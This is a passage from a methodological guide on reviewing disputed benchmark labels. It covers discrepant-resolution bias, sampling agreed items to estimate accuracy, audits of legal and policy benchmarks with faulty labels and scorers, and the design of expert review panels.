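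Reviewers relying on this defense can't tell from the disagreements alone which situation they are in. The number *s* concerns items on which the model and the label agree, so reviewers have to check some of those items to estimate it. They can then calculate the accuracy properly and no longer need the shortcut.

*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review by Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), reports that discrepant resolution is typically not recommended because of its bias. Researchers still use it. In *Prevalence of Chlamydia infection among women visiting a gynaecology outpatient department* (2010), resolving the disagreements raised a DNA test's specificity from 88.6% to 93.6% and the share of its positive results that were correct from 71.0% to 84.3%. Sensitivity rose slightly, and the share of negative results that were correct stayed the same. Discrepant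 resolution cannot lower any of these four measures. *Clinical Performance of the Xpert® CT/NG Test* (2022) reports a sensitivity of 100% for chlamydia in urine samples "after discrepant resolution".

Others investigate disagreements without using them to improve the score. Esteban, Salar-Vidal and colleagues (2023), in *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, tested 1,544 samples of joint fluid for a study they submitted to the FDA. Further testing agreed with the new panel on 76 of 79 apparent false positives, and with the comparison method on 14 of 20 apparent misses. They published the original performance figures instead of using these results to improve them, and put the investigation in a separate table, where readers can see that most of the "false positives" were probably real. A benchmark team can likewise keep its original score and report its review of disputed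 labels separately.

### A benchmark with 1,000 items

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether a contract clause complies with a policy, the labels are wrong on 80 items and the model is wrong on 120. Both are wrong on 40 items, and they agree on those because there are only two possible answers.

| | Items | Raw score | After a perfect review of disagreements | True accuracy |
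| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 840 | credit | credit | credit |
| Label wrong, model right | 40 | no credit | credit | credit |
| Label right, model wrong | 80 | no credit | no credit | no credit |
| Both wrong | 40 | credit | credit | no credit |
| **Score** | 1,000 | **88%** | **92%** | **88%** |

The raw score happens to equal the true accuracy because the model unfairly lost 40 marks and unfairly gained another 40. Perfect reviewers who examine only the 120 disagreements will correct 40 labels, all in the model's favor, and raise the score to 92%. The answer key will be more accurate than before, but the score will be four points above the true accuracy.

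Reviewers who decide by coin flip raise the model's score even further, to 94%, because they side with it on about 60 of the 120 disagreements. They miss half of the label errors and overturn about 40 correct labels. Reviewers who always side with the model would raise the score to 100%. Under this design, careless or deferential reviewing produces a higher score than careful reviewing, which is a problem if the model's developer is paying for the review.

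Reviewers can correct this by also checking some of the 880 agreed items. Suppose they draw 200 at random and judge them as carefully as the disputed ones. Since 40 of the 880 are wrong, they should find about nine errors, a rate of 4.5%. At that rate, the 880 agreed items contain about 39.6 shared errors. The model was therefore right on about 880 − 39.6 = 840.4 agreed items and on 40 disputed ones, for an estimated accuracy of 88.0%.

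In general, let *N* be the number of items in the test and *A* the number on which the model and the label agree. The reviewers check every disagreement and find the model right on *c* of them. They also check a random sample of *m* agreed items and find *k* of them wrong, so the error rate in the sample is *p* = *k*/*m*. Then:

estimated accuracy = (*A* × (1 − *p*) + *c*) / *N*

standard error = (*A*/*N*) × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*m*)

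The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary from one random sample to another. Here it is 0.88 × √(0.045 × 0.955/200) = 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, from roughly 85.5% to 90.6%, which excludes both the 92% from perfect reviewers and the 94% from the coin. The formula slightly overstates the uncertainty because the sample covers nearly a quarter of the agreed items. The usual correction reduces the standard error to 1.1 points.

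These figures describe the model's accuracy on these particular 1,000 questions. Predicting its accuracy on other questions of the same kind also requires accounting for chance in which questions ended up on the test. The formulas in Hawkins and colleagues include this second source of chance, which brings the standard error here to about 1.5 points.

Checking all the disagreements and a sample of the agreed items is also more efficient than drawing one random sample from the whole test. The reviewers in the example judged 320 items. If they had drawn those 320 at random from the full 1,000, the standard error would have been about 1.8 points instead of 1.3. In their medical example, Hawkins and colleagues check 200 specimens from each of the four combinations of results, 800 in all, and calculate that the same precision would otherwise take about 1,450 checks.

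An estimate of the model's overall accuracy has to weight the disputed and agreed items by their shares of the benchmark. The model was right on 40 of the 120 disputed items and about 191 of the 200 sampled from the agreed items, which gives 231 of 320, or 72%. That figure is not a valid estimate of overall accuracy, because the reviewers looked at every disputed item but fewer than a quarter of the agreed ones. The FDA warns against this kind of naive calculation when researchers verify only some of their cases.

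The sample also gives a better estimate of the answer key's error rate. Reviewing only the disagreements finds 40 wrong labels, which suggests an error rate of 4%. Adding the estimated 39.6 errors among the agreed items raises this to the correct rate of 8%.

### How many agreed items to check

A team can also use the formula to choose a sample size. In the example, reviewers would need to check about 330 agreed items to bring the standard error down to one point. With only 50, the standard error would be about 2.6 points, making the interval too wide to distinguish 88% from 92%. The error rate isn't known in advance, so the team has to guess it or estimate it from a small pilot.

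If the reviewers find no errors in *m* items, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which is wrong. A rough rule is that the true error rate could then be as high as 3/*m*, with 95% confidence. If they find no errors in 200 items, the error rate could still be 1.5%, or about 13 of the 880 agreed items.

The sample of agreed items has to be random. Reviewers who pick out agreed items that look suspicious will find more errors for the same effort, but they can't apply that error rate to the rest of the test. A targeted search like the one by Northcutt and colleagues gives only a lower bound on the number of errors. A team can do both, provided it reports the targeted search separately and uses only the random sample for the estimate.

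Even a low rate of reviewer error matters here because there are so many agreed items. Suppose each reviewer gives the wrong verdict on 5% of items. Scaled up from the sample, that would produce 42 false errors among the 840 items that both the model and the label got right, about as many as the 40 real errors. The estimated accuracy would drop to about 84%. Reviewers' mistakes can lower the score in this way once agreed items are sampled, although they can only raise it when disagreements alone are reviewed. A quick spot check of agreed items is therefore not enough, and any verdict that overturns an agreed answer needs as much support as one that settles a dispute.

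The FDA avoids this problem by requiring a reference standard, which most legal and ethical questions don't have. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues note that researchers still need to establish whether sampling the agreed cases adequately removes the bias when the resolving test is itself imperfect. For a benchmark of legal or ethical judgment, the calculation can at most estimate how often the review panel would endorse the model's answers. That estimate is still much more informative than a score that mixes the panel's verdicts on some items with unchecked labels on the others.

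If a review of disagreements turns up an error in the answer key, like the $387 tax refund, the benchmark's owner should correct it but should not present the model's recomputed score as its accuracy. Faults in a scoring program are easier to deal with because the repaired program can rescore every output, including those it had accepted before, so the model can lose marks as well as gain them.

### Comparing two models

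Reviewing only one model's disagreements can also make two equally good models score differently. Suppose a second model takes the same 1,000-item test and is also wrong on 120 items, but different ones. It repeats the 40 label errors that the first model avoided and avoids the 40 that the first model repeated. Its other 80 errors are on items with correct labels. Both models have a raw score and a true accuracy of 88%.

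Now the reviewers examine only the items where the first model disagrees with the label. They correct the 40 labels that the first model had right, and its score rises to 92%. The second model had agreed with those 40 wrong labels, so its score falls to 84%. It also gets no credit for the 40 items where it was right and both the label and the first model were wrong, because nobody has reviewed them. The two models are equally accurate, so the eight-point gap comes entirely from the choice of whose disagreements to review. A developer who audits a public benchmark with its own model and submits corrections can produce this effect in good faith.

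In this example, reviewing every item on which either model differs from the label exposes all 80 wrong labels and puts both models back at 88%. With real models, this review will miss some wrong labels because every model repeats them, so the random sample should come from the items on which all the models agree with the label.

If the only aim is to find out which of two models is better, and by how much, reviewers can skip the items on which the models give the same answer. The models are either both right or both wrong on each of those items, so the items can't affect the difference between their scores. In the example, reviewers would find that each model is right equally often on the remaining items.

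This is consistent with the FDA's position that resolving disagreements can show which of two tests is right more often but not how much more, because the FDA is referring to relative performance. In its example, the nine resolved cases show that the new test made seven fewer errors than the older one. They don't show whether the new test made one error and the older one eight, which would be a large relative improvement, or eight and fifteen, which was actually the case. Similarly, when two models answer the same benchmark questions, resolving their disagreements gives the gap between them in percentage points but not their error rates.

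### A review that looked beyond the disagreements

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, September 2026) follows most of this advice. It compares models that serve as judges, meaning that they evaluate other models' answers. JEV is a cheap, fast judge that returns a probability for each possible verdict and no explanation. The researchers wanted to know whether the gap between JEV and GPT-6 Astra, a much more expensive OpenAI model, reflected real errors by JEV or bad labels. They used 990 items from three benchmarks. In RewardBench and JudgeBench, the judge picks the better of two responses, and in HaluEval it decides whether the supplied evidence supports an answer. None of the three tests legal or ethical judgment, but the design would transfer easily.

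The researchers selected all 163 items on which at least one judge differed from the label. Only one judge matched the label on 108 of these, and neither did on 55. The researchers added 20 control items on which both judges had matched the label. A member of the research team then reviewed all 183 items without seeing the labels, the judges' verdicts, or which group an item came from. The reviewer could also answer that both responses were acceptable, that neither was, or that it was impossible to tell, and the researchers counted all of these answers as undecided.

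| Benchmark | Judges split: reviewer sided with GPT-6 / JEV / undecided | Neither judge matched the label: reviewer sided with label / judges / undecided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RewardBench | 17 / 5 / 7 | 4 / 5 / 5 |
| JudgeBench | 57 / 1 / 11 | 4 / 1 / 10 |
| HaluEval | 8 / 2 / 0 | 1 / 24 / 1 |

Bad labels did not explain GPT-6's lead over JEV on JudgeBench. Of the 69 items where the two judges split, the reviewer sided with GPT-6 on 57 and with JEV on one. GPT-6 led by 14.6 percentage points when scored against the labels and by 16.0 when scored against the reviewer's judgments, so the labels had slightly understated its lead. This is the best supported result of the review because it depends only on items where the judges gave different answers.

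On HaluEval, 24 of the 26 items that both judges "missed" had wrong labels, and 23 of those labels called an answer unsupported when the evidence did support it. A team that reviewed only the items where the two judges disagreed with each other would have found none of the 24 errors. But a label isn't necessarily wrong when two strong models reject it. On JudgeBench, the reviewer clearly sided with the judges on only one of 15 such items and couldn't decide on ten. The researchers describe these as the questions with more than one defensible option, and a legal or ethical benchmark is likely to have many of them.

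The reviewer clearly overturned 28 of the 240 HaluEval labels, and replacing those labels reversed the ranking of JEV and GPT-6. JEV's score rose from 87.5% to 95.8%, while GPT-6's rose from 86.7% to 98.3%.

The control items make it harder for the reviewer to assume that something is wrong with every item, and they show whether the reviewer overturns good labels. The reviewer agreed with the label on 18 of the 20 controls and was undecided on the other two. But only about a ninth of the items were controls, so a reviewer who knew the design could still guess that any given item was probably in dispute.

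Li and colleagues disclose other weaknesses in the study. They planned to use two human reviewers, but an AI model, Claude Fable 5.1, did the second review. It agreed well with the human reviewer on HaluEval and JudgeBench (kappas of 0.81 and 0.74) and poorly on RewardBench (0.29). One of the paper's authors, who had already seen the overall results but not the answers for individual items, settled the 39 items on which the two reviewers disagreed. The AI reviewer may also share blind spots with the AI judges under review, and nobody rechecked the items where it wrongly agreed with the human.

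The corrected HaluEval scores also need more caution than the comparison between the two judges. Both judges matched the label on 827 of the 990 items, and the reviewer checked only 20 of those as controls. The reviewer found no clear error in the 20, but that is consistent with an error rate as high as about 14%, so the controls can't show how many mistakes the labels and both judges share. Li and colleagues therefore present the corrected scores as a test of how sensitive the results are to the labels, not as new accuracy figures. Finding no errors in 200 controls would have lowered the 14% upper limit to about 1.5%.

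## Checking a disputed label against its source

Before a panel debates a disputed item, one reviewer should check it against the benchmark's own materials. The reviewer assembles the model's exact input, including any worked examples in the prompt, and tries to derive the answer from the policy, the question and the facts alone. The reviewer then runs the scoring program on that answer, written in the different ways a model might write it. These checks settle disputes over items like the $387 tax refund without expert opinion, and they show what the panel will have to decide on the rest.

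### An audit of nine benchmarks

In November 2026, Xiao and Cai published the results of such checks on nine public benchmarks. Their subjects include US tax and bankruptcy law, immigration appeals, British public guidance, airline baggage fees, basketball contracts and office work by AI agents. Xiao and Cai chose benchmarks in which a model must apply a supplied policy to a case, and whose inputs, code or scoring programs they could inspect.

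Each defect report had to identify the faulty component and the exact released version it came from. It also had to include a complete example of the fault (a "witness"), a control or source trace to test the proposed explanation, and an account of how the fault affects scoring. Reports proposed a new label only if it followed from the information available to the model.

In one item from ConditionalQA, a benchmark of questions about public guidance, Lucy has a grievance meeting with her employer. The question asks who may accompany her, other than a colleague or her union representative, if company policy allows it. The label lists four kinds of companion, including a colleague and a union representative, even though the question excludes both. A second item serves as a control, with the same guidance and facts, but asks only who may accompany Lucy. All four answers are correct there, which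 confirms that the guidance is fine and that the first label is wrong for its question.

The defects fall into four classes:

- The label contradicts the policy and the facts.
- The reference program, which computes the stored answer, is faulty but still produces an answer that passes.
- The scoring program rejects a good answer or accepts an incomplete one.
- The material shown to the model does not support the label.

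The audit can't show how common these defects are, because Xiao and Cai picked the benchmarks deliberately. Some checks covered every item in a release, but others covered only a few selected cases. AI models helped interpret the policies, no domain experts took part, and the reviewers of each proposed repair could see the finding they were checking. These limits matter little for the arithmetic faults, which anyone can reproduce, but they matter more for claims about what a policy means.

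### One missing step on a tax form

The mistake behind the $387 refund, a negative subtotal that should have been entered as zero, also affected other RuleArena Tax labels. Xiao and Cai corrected only that step in the program that computes the labels, then recomputed all 300 and found that 27 changed. They then rescored the answers of Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, OpenAI's GPT6 Luna and Google's Gemma 4 31B.

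| Model | Accepted before | Accepted after | Newly accepted | Newly rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haiku 5.5 | 209 | 224 | 16 | 1 |
| GPT6 Luna | 241 | 261 | 20 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 195 | 220 | 25 | 0 |

The gap between Haiku and Gemma fell from 14 items to 4, though the order of the three models stayed the same.

Xiao and Cai applied the missing step to every item, whether or not a model had disagreed with the label, so a model could also lose marks. Haiku lost a mark on one item because it had included an extra $2,243 of child tax credit in the refund. Its answer matched the old label of $10,771, but the corrected refund is $8,528.

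The models' written work mostly supports the correction. In 48 of the 61 newly accepted answers, the model explicitly replaced a negative subtotal with zero, and in the other 13 it reached zero without explaining how. But a matching total doesn't show that every step was right. On one item Gemma added up its credits to $8,841 instead of $7,841, which didn't change the answer because both sums exceeded the $6,382 of tax. The corrected labels aren't guaranteed to be right either, because all 300 still use zero for a value that is missing from the input.

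### Right answers from faulty programs

DeonticBench supplies a statute, the facts of a case, and a reference program for each item. In one item, Alice's father Bob is her dependent, and the statute allows a $2,000 exemption for each of them. The program counts Bob twice and leaves Alice out but still reaches the right total of $4,000. Removing only the double count would make the tax figure wrong.

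Another program ignores the lower limits of the tax brackets, so it produces three tax bills for the same couple: $7,208, $5,820 and $964. It passes because the test checks only whether $7,208 is among them. Xiao and Cai found discrepancies in 20 of the 618 programs they screened, but found no grounds in these to change a label. A reviewer who reruns a benchmark's program and gets the stored answer still has to compare the program with the rule.

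OpenExempt, a benchmark on bankruptcy law, gives models some intermediate steps already solved. One item lists $4,450 as the most an exemption can protect for an $8,200 car, but the stored final answer uses the same exemption to protect all $8,200. Conflicts like this affect 33 of the 100 items of that type. If $4,450 is the maximum, the stored answer is wrong, but the conflict alone doesn't show which figure is legally correct.

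Xiao and Cai also tested whether the supplied figures mislead models. They adapted 69 of these items so that each had a definite answer, then gave models the released figures, recalculated figures, or none. Haiku answered 50 items acceptably with the released figures, 68 with the recalculated ones and 69 with none. The results changed much less for Luna (66, 68 and 69, in the same order) and Gemma (65, 64 and 69). A model misled this way does give a wrong answer, but a reviewer who blames only the model will miss that the benchmark's figures contributed to the error.

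### Testing the scoring program

Because the scorer for LegalBench's tax calculations deletes decimal points, it can also accept wrong answers. When the label is $259,487, it accepts $2,594.87, which is a hundred times too small. Submitting the labels themselves as answers can reveal scoring faults. In this task, the labels score only 92 out of 96, because the scorer can't give credit when the right answer is zero. This test misses the decimal fault because the labels are whole dollars, so a reviewer should also submit the same amounts with cents.

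When Xiao and Cai repaired this scorer, 241 judgments changed across the three models, 229 because of decimals and 12 because of zeros. Luna had ranked first with 9 accepted answers, against 8 for each of the other two models, but ranked last with 87 after the repair. Each model had answered each item only once, so neither ranking is reliable. A user had already reported the decimal fault publicly in September 2026, which is a good reason to search a benchmark's issue reports before starting a review.

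Much smaller faults could change the order of models on a close leaderboard. Only 0.26 percentage points separated the top three models in Vals AI's *LegalBench* ranking of October 13, 2026, though there is no evidence that this fault affected their scores.

Other scorers check too little. A scheduling task in WorkArena++ allows at most an hour between requests, but its scorer uses a limit of 24 hours and accepts a two-hour gap. The scorer for the budget task described earlier doesn't penalize reversed verdicts, but it lowered the score from 1 to 0.25 when one total was changed from $11,917 to $11,918. Xiao and Cai wrote these test answers themselves, so the results don't show how often real agents benefit from the faults.

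Some repairs to a benchmark lower models' scores. ConditionalQA's scorer averages only over the questions for which a model submitted an answer. A model that answers 284 of 285 questions correctly scores 100% if it skips the last one, but less if it answers it wrongly. Xiao and Cai asked three models all 285 questions and required answers in a fixed data format. Failed submissions left Luna with 24 missing answers and Gemma with 53. Counting these as zero lowered Luna's score from 52.3% to 47.9% and Gemma's from 58.0% to 47.2%. Haiku had no missing answers and stayed at 58.6%, so its lead over Gemma grew from 0.6 points to 11.4.

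Reviewing disputed labels would not have uncovered this fault, because a question without an answer never appears as a disagreement. Xiao and Cai note that a benchmark could reject incomplete submissions instead of counting missing answers as zero.

### Why an unsupported label may still be right

A label is unsupported if the policy, question and facts shown to the model don't justify it. That is a reason to doubt the item, but it doesn't make the opposite answer correct. The LegalBench item with the missing tax rates asks whether Alice, who has a taxable income of $97,407, owes $24,056. The label is "yes", but the statute excerpt breaks off before the rates. According to the full statute, the tax is $17,544 plus 31% of income above $76,400:

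17,544 + 0.31 × (97,407 − 76,400) = 24,056.17

The label is correct, so changing it to "no" would introduce an error. A model can't work out the answer from the excerpt alone, but it can answer correctly by recalling the tax code.

Sometimes even the full source doesn't supply a replacement label. In a ConditionalQA item, an employer announces 25 redundancies without a full consultation, and the question is whether it is acceptable not to hold one. The label is an unconditional "yes", although the guidance tells employers always to consult. But "no" isn't clearly correct either, because the employer may have held a partial consultation, and some of its duties depend on dates and workplace details that the item omits. Xiao and Cai left the answer unresolved.

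Xiao and Cai also rejected some proposed corrections as false alarms. One item asks whether an applicant can request permission to appeal to a higher tribunal, and the label is "yes". The request has to meet deadlines and other procedural requirements, but the question is only whether the applicant can ask, so the label stands. Another proposed correction would have changed "yes" to "no" because a court has to appoint the person as a deputy. They kept the "yes" because needing a court's approval is different from being forbidden, though reviewers looking for errors can easily confuse the two.

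Identical items with different labels are strong evidence of a fault, and finding them with a program requires no legal knowledge. PolicyGuardBench asks whether a web agent's recorded actions broke a policy. Among its 59,997 items, Xiao and Cai found 279 groups in which the instructions and inputs are identical but the labels conflict. The benchmark's "strict" release keeps the same action record from appearing in both training and test data. Its test set has 60 such groups, involving 143 of 11,545 items.

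A model that always gives the same answer to the same input cannot match every label when copies of that input are labeled differently. If two copies are labeled "violation" and one "no violation", the model will disagree with at least one label. Across all 60 groups, the less common labels add up to at least 61 unavoidable disagreements, so such a model can score at most about 99.5%.

The count doesn't show which labels are wrong, and there may be fewer than 61 mistakes. In *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, Wen, Mo and colleagues (2025) describe building the benchmark by merging repeated actions, cutting some long records short, and having an AI model imitate human labels, with people reviewing the doubtful cases. This shortening may have made two different records identical, so each label could be correct for its original record. A person or the AI model may also have mislabeled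 one of them. When people relabeled a sample of 287 items, they agreed with 89.8% of the original labels, and Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements to ambiguous policies or records.

The cause of one such conflict is clearer in ShARC, a benchmark of questions about eligibility rules. Two items describe the same nursing student asking about a benefit for Native Americans. One is labeled "No", and the other is labeled with a follow-up question asking whether the student is Native American. The item labeled "No" has a note that answers this question, but the model never sees the note.

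A policy can also support several answers. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, distinguishes labels that contradict the policy on any reading from labels that reflect one of several defensible readings. Labels of the first kind should be replaced, while the second kind calls for a clearer policy or more than one accepted answer. Cao found the second problem in 7 of 50 airline customer service tasks in the τ²-bench benchmark. For example, under the policy, agents should offer compensation "after confirming facts and changing or cancelling" a reservation. The models usually treated a change or cancellation as a requirement and withheld compensation, but the labeled answers include compensation without one. On one of these tasks, three models failed all 12 attempts.

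The benchmark's next version fixed these tasks one at a time and left the ambiguous policy unchanged. As a result, one task now allows customers to upgrade a basic ticket in order to change the flight, while another forbids this under the same clause, a conflict that clarifying the policy would have resolved.

Dropping the seven tasks would raise GPT-5's score from 60.0% to 64.5%, and the other two models' scores by less than a percentage point. Cao identified the ambiguous clauses before looking at any agent's work, which guards against calling a clause ambiguous just to excuse a model's failure. But Cao confirmed a task as affected only if at least one attempt at it had failed. Removing only tasks with failures tends to raise scores, much as reviewing only disagreements does.

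### Asking labelers to judge each other's reasons

When the source doesn't settle an item, labelers may disagree because one of them made a mistake or because they hold different views. The labels alone don't show which. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to distinguish the two by having labelers write down their reasons and revisit them later.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues used items that ask whether a statement follows from a short text, contradicts it, or neither. They drew 500 items from a collection on which earlier labelers had disagreed. Four annotators each chose one or more labels per item and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label, producing 1,933 reasons in total. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the reasons for each item, including their own, without names and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. They didn't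 have to agree. The researchers count a label as an error if none of the people who chose it still accept their own reason.

One text says that students of human misery "can savor" its sadness, and the statement to be judged is that they will be delighted by it. One annotator chose "follows" because they thought savoring implies delight, and another chose "neither" because they thought the text left the matter open. Both stood by their reasons on a second reading, although two of the other three annotators rejected the reason for "follows". A third annotator had chosen "contradicts" because savoring means understanding, not enjoying, but rejected that reason on the second reading. "Follows" and "neither" therefore remain as a real disagreement, and "contradicts" counts as an error.

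The annotators had given the 500 items 878 distinct labels, or 1.76 per item. By this definition, 129 of these were errors, and removing them leaves 1.50 per item. Agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like kappa but also handles more than two annotators. Some increase is expected when annotators withdraw labels that others had not chosen.

A stricter test keeps a reason only if at least two of the other three annotators accept it. Agreement then reaches 0.69, but the test would delete "follows" in the misery example, a minority view that its annotator still held after seeing the objections. It would also keep "contradicts" on an item about newspaper prices, because two annotators found the reason convincing even though the one who gave it had withdrawn the label.

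Judging the reasons for labels found more errors than counting votes. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels by how few approvals their reasons received from the other annotators, and 47 of the 100 most doubtful labels were errors. When the labels were ranked by how few of 100 crowd workers had chosen them, only 35 of the 100 most doubtful were errors.

The method depends heavily on people's willingness to admit mistakes. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalyzed the same data and found that whether annotators rejected their own reasons depended much more on the annotator than on the item. On ambiguous items, annotators were far more likely to disagree with the consensus but less likely to reject their own reasons. These estimates are rough because there were only four annotators. Still, it is good evidence of a mistake when annotators reject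 their own reasons, though those who stand by a label may just be stubborn.

Reviewers should take particular care with reasons written by AI models. Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025), in *EVADE*, had four models write reasons for the same 500 items, and the models justified nearly every possible label. When the models rated their own reasons one at a time, three of the four gave average scores of at least 0.8 out of 1. The scores fell when the models also saw the competing reasons, in one case from 0.85 to 0.65. A plausible argument for a label is therefore weak evidence by itself, and reviewers should see the arguments for all candidate answers together.

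Weber-Genzel and colleagues' method would probably suit legal and ethical items, though they did not try it on any. A labeler who chose "30 days" for an appeal against a federal agency would probably withdraw their reason after seeing a colleague cite the 60-day rule, whereas two lawyers who disagree about whether three weeks is a "reasonable time" would probably both stand by theirs. Annotators must write their reasons when they choose their labels, so using the method on a benchmark that kept only its labels would require new annotators. People sometimes give bad reasons for correct answers, so before deleting a label whose reason was withdrawn, a reviewer should check whether a better reason supports it.

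## Assembling an expert panel: what medical annotation shows

When the source materials don't settle an item, the usual next step is to ask a panel of experts. Medicine has long used panels to diagnose conditions that no single test can settle, such as dementia and heart failure. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 81 studies in which a panel set the diagnosis. It found 17 combinations of how experts first read the cases, how they decided, and how they handled disagreements. *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Kellerhuis, Jenniskens and colleagues, 2025) covered 318 later studies, 31% of which evaluated software such as AI models. Both reviews conclude that researchers know little about which design works best. Still, simple arithmetic and a few experiments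 favor certain choices.

### How many experts

The median panel in the later review had three members. Suppose three experts each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 85% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, meaning that one expert's mistake makes another's no more likely. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 0.614 + 0.325 = 0.939

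So the panel is right 93.9% of the time. The middle column of the table shows the accuracy of larger panels, which improves less with each added pair of experts.

| Experts | Majority right, independent mistakes | Majority right, same mistake on 10% of items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 89.2% |
| 5 | 97.3% | 89.9% |
| 7 | 98.8% | 90.0% |

In the right-hand column, the experts share a blind spot. Each is still right 85% of the time overall, but they all give the same wrong answer on a tenth of the items. No panel drawn from this group can be right more than 90% of the time, however large it is, and it will be unanimous on the shared errors. Lawyers who all learned about the Kansas damages cap but missed the ruling that ended it would make this kind of error. A reviewer adding two more experts should therefore look for people with different training.

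Voting can also lower accuracy. If each expert is right only 40% of the time on some kind of question, a majority of three is right 35% of the time.

Real experts can come close to the middle column. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) reports a study led by Google researchers in which three ophthalmologists graded 1,813 photographs of retinas for damage from diabetes. Three retina specialists set the reference standard. Individually, the ophthalmologists found 75% to 76% of the cases that the specialists considered moderate or worse. Their majority vote found 83.8%, close to the roughly 85% expected if their misses had been independent. These figures can't reveal errors that the ophthalmologists shared with the specialists.

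Bertens and colleagues recommend an odd number of members if the panel votes. Yet in their review, panels of two were the most common, appearing in 29 of the 63 studies that reported panel size.

### Whom to choose

Specialists probably make fewer mistakes than generalists. The retina specialists' majority vote, taken before any discussion, found 88.1% of the moderate or worse cases, compared with 83.8% for the ophthalmologists. The comparison is biased toward the specialists, though, because they also set the standard used to score both groups.

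A panel with mixed expertise is useful when a question crosses fields. Whether a divorced parent may claim a tax credit for a child, for example, can depend on both tax law and the custody order. Members of a mixed panel are also less likely to share a blind spot. Of the medical studies reviewed by Kellerhuis and colleagues, 63% used experts from one field and 23% combined several. Bertens and colleagues complain that many studies call panel members "experts" without giving their profession or experience. For a legal panel, the equivalent information includes where each member is qualified to practice.

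Experts can also share assumptions with the system they are judging. *Reply to Schouten et al*, part of an exchange about criteria for diagnosing a type of chronic pain, acknowledges that the criteria and the expert panel used to test them drew on the same concepts, which may inflate the agreement between them. Ethicists who helped write a model's guidelines would also tend to agree with its answers, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the answers are right.

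*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, collected three blind reviews of each of 45 case solutions and a fourth from the person who had written the task. The agreement figures exclude the fourth review because that reviewer knew the intended solution. When a label is disputed, the original labeler can explain it but shouldn't vote on whether it stands.

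### Reading alone before talking

Panel members should record an answer before they hear anyone else's. The voting arithmetic assumes that members make mistakes independently, and a member who has heard a colleague's answer may repeat that colleague's mistake. Recording answers separately first also lets the organizers measure agreement and limit discussion to the items that need it.

In *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies*, Handels, Wolfs and colleagues (2014) tried a panel of three experts on the cases of 11 patients who might have had a disease such as Alzheimer's. Each expert read the case summaries alone and answered questions on a web form, which locked the answers. The three then met to discuss the cases where any of their answers differed. A facilitator made sure everyone could speak and asked for arguments.

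Each expert took about six minutes to read a case, and the group took about eight and a half minutes to discuss one. At that pace, three experts could each read 100 items and discuss 25 of them together in about 41 hours of combined time. Legal items with long source documents would take longer.

If a panel discusses only the items its members disagreed on, it never catches the mistakes they all made. A review of only the disagreements between a model and a label has the same problem. The organizers can estimate how common shared mistakes are by adding a random sample of unanimous items to the meeting.

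### Voting or discussing

A vote takes little effort and keeps the members' judgments independent, but it discards anything only one member noticed. Gulshan and colleagues used majority decisions as the standard for an earlier version of the retina model, published in 2016. Krause and colleagues compared that method with discussion. Their three specialists graded every image alone on a five-step scale, from no disease to the most severe form, and then discussed any image they had graded differently until they agreed.

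After the discussions, 210 of the 1,813 images counted as moderate or worse. The individual specialists had found 74% to 82% of these. Their majority vote had found 185, and discussion added the other 25. In all, discussion changed the majority's grade on 113 images, making it more severe on 97 of them.

The direction of the changes suggests that discussion helped because a specialist could point out a lesion that colleagues had missed. Early signs of the disease are tiny, so two of three specialists may overlook one and outvote the specialist who saw it. A specialist later examined the 193 images on which the ophthalmologists' vote differed from the specialists' agreed grade. The most common cause, in 69 images, was a missed microaneurysm, a small bulge in a blood vessel. Another 39 differences involved artifacts, such as marks from dust on the lens that resemble disease.

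Legal questions often have this structure. If two lawyers answer "30 days" to the question about appealing against a federal agency and the third has found the 60-day rule, a vote gives the wrong answer, but the third lawyer can quickly correct it by showing the others the rule. Discussion is most valuable when a panel member can point to something the others can check.

However, part of the measured advantage is true by definition, because Krause and colleagues treated the agreed grade as correct and so counted every change the specialists made in discussion as an improvement. They had no outside evidence, such as a more detailed scan, to show that the three specialists were right about the 25 extra cases.

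The specialists also discussed what the grades meant. They found that the official definitions left gray areas, for instance between moderate and severe disease, and agreed on more precise ones. Afterward they said their grading had been more precise than everyday clinical practice. They also discovered that some of them had been using the wrong distance when judging a related condition, swelling at the center of the retina. Correcting the distance enforced the existing protocol, but the more precise definitions added to it. When a legal or ethics panel refines its definitions, it should write down the new rule and apply it to every item, including those already decided. If the rule goes beyond what the policy says, the organization that owns the policy has to approve it.

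The choice between voting and discussion also affected how much the AI model seemed to improve. Krause and colleagues measured performance on a scale where 1 means the model ranks every diseased image above every healthy one. For moderate or worse disease, the 2016 model scored 0.952 against the specialists' majority vote and 0.942 against their agreed grades. The new model scored 0.986 against both, a gain of 0.034 against the vote and 0.044 against the agreed grades. For mild or worse disease, sharper input images raised the score by about 0.01 against the vote but by 0.032 against the agreed grades, from 0.952 to 0.984. The majority vote had labeled 58 of the 125 mild cases healthy, so scoring against it probably penalized the model for detecting real signs of disease.

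Discussion can also increase agreement without improving accuracy. In the study by Handels and colleagues, average agreement on the final diagnosis rose from 52% before the meeting to 94% after it, but the experts' average confidence stayed at 85%. Some of the agreement came from a scoring rule that let a diagnosis of mixed Alzheimer's and vascular disease count as either one. None of the experts felt unable to speak, though one thought the members had unequal shares in the discussion. With only three experts and 11 patients, the study shows that the procedure is practical but not whether it produces better diagnoses.

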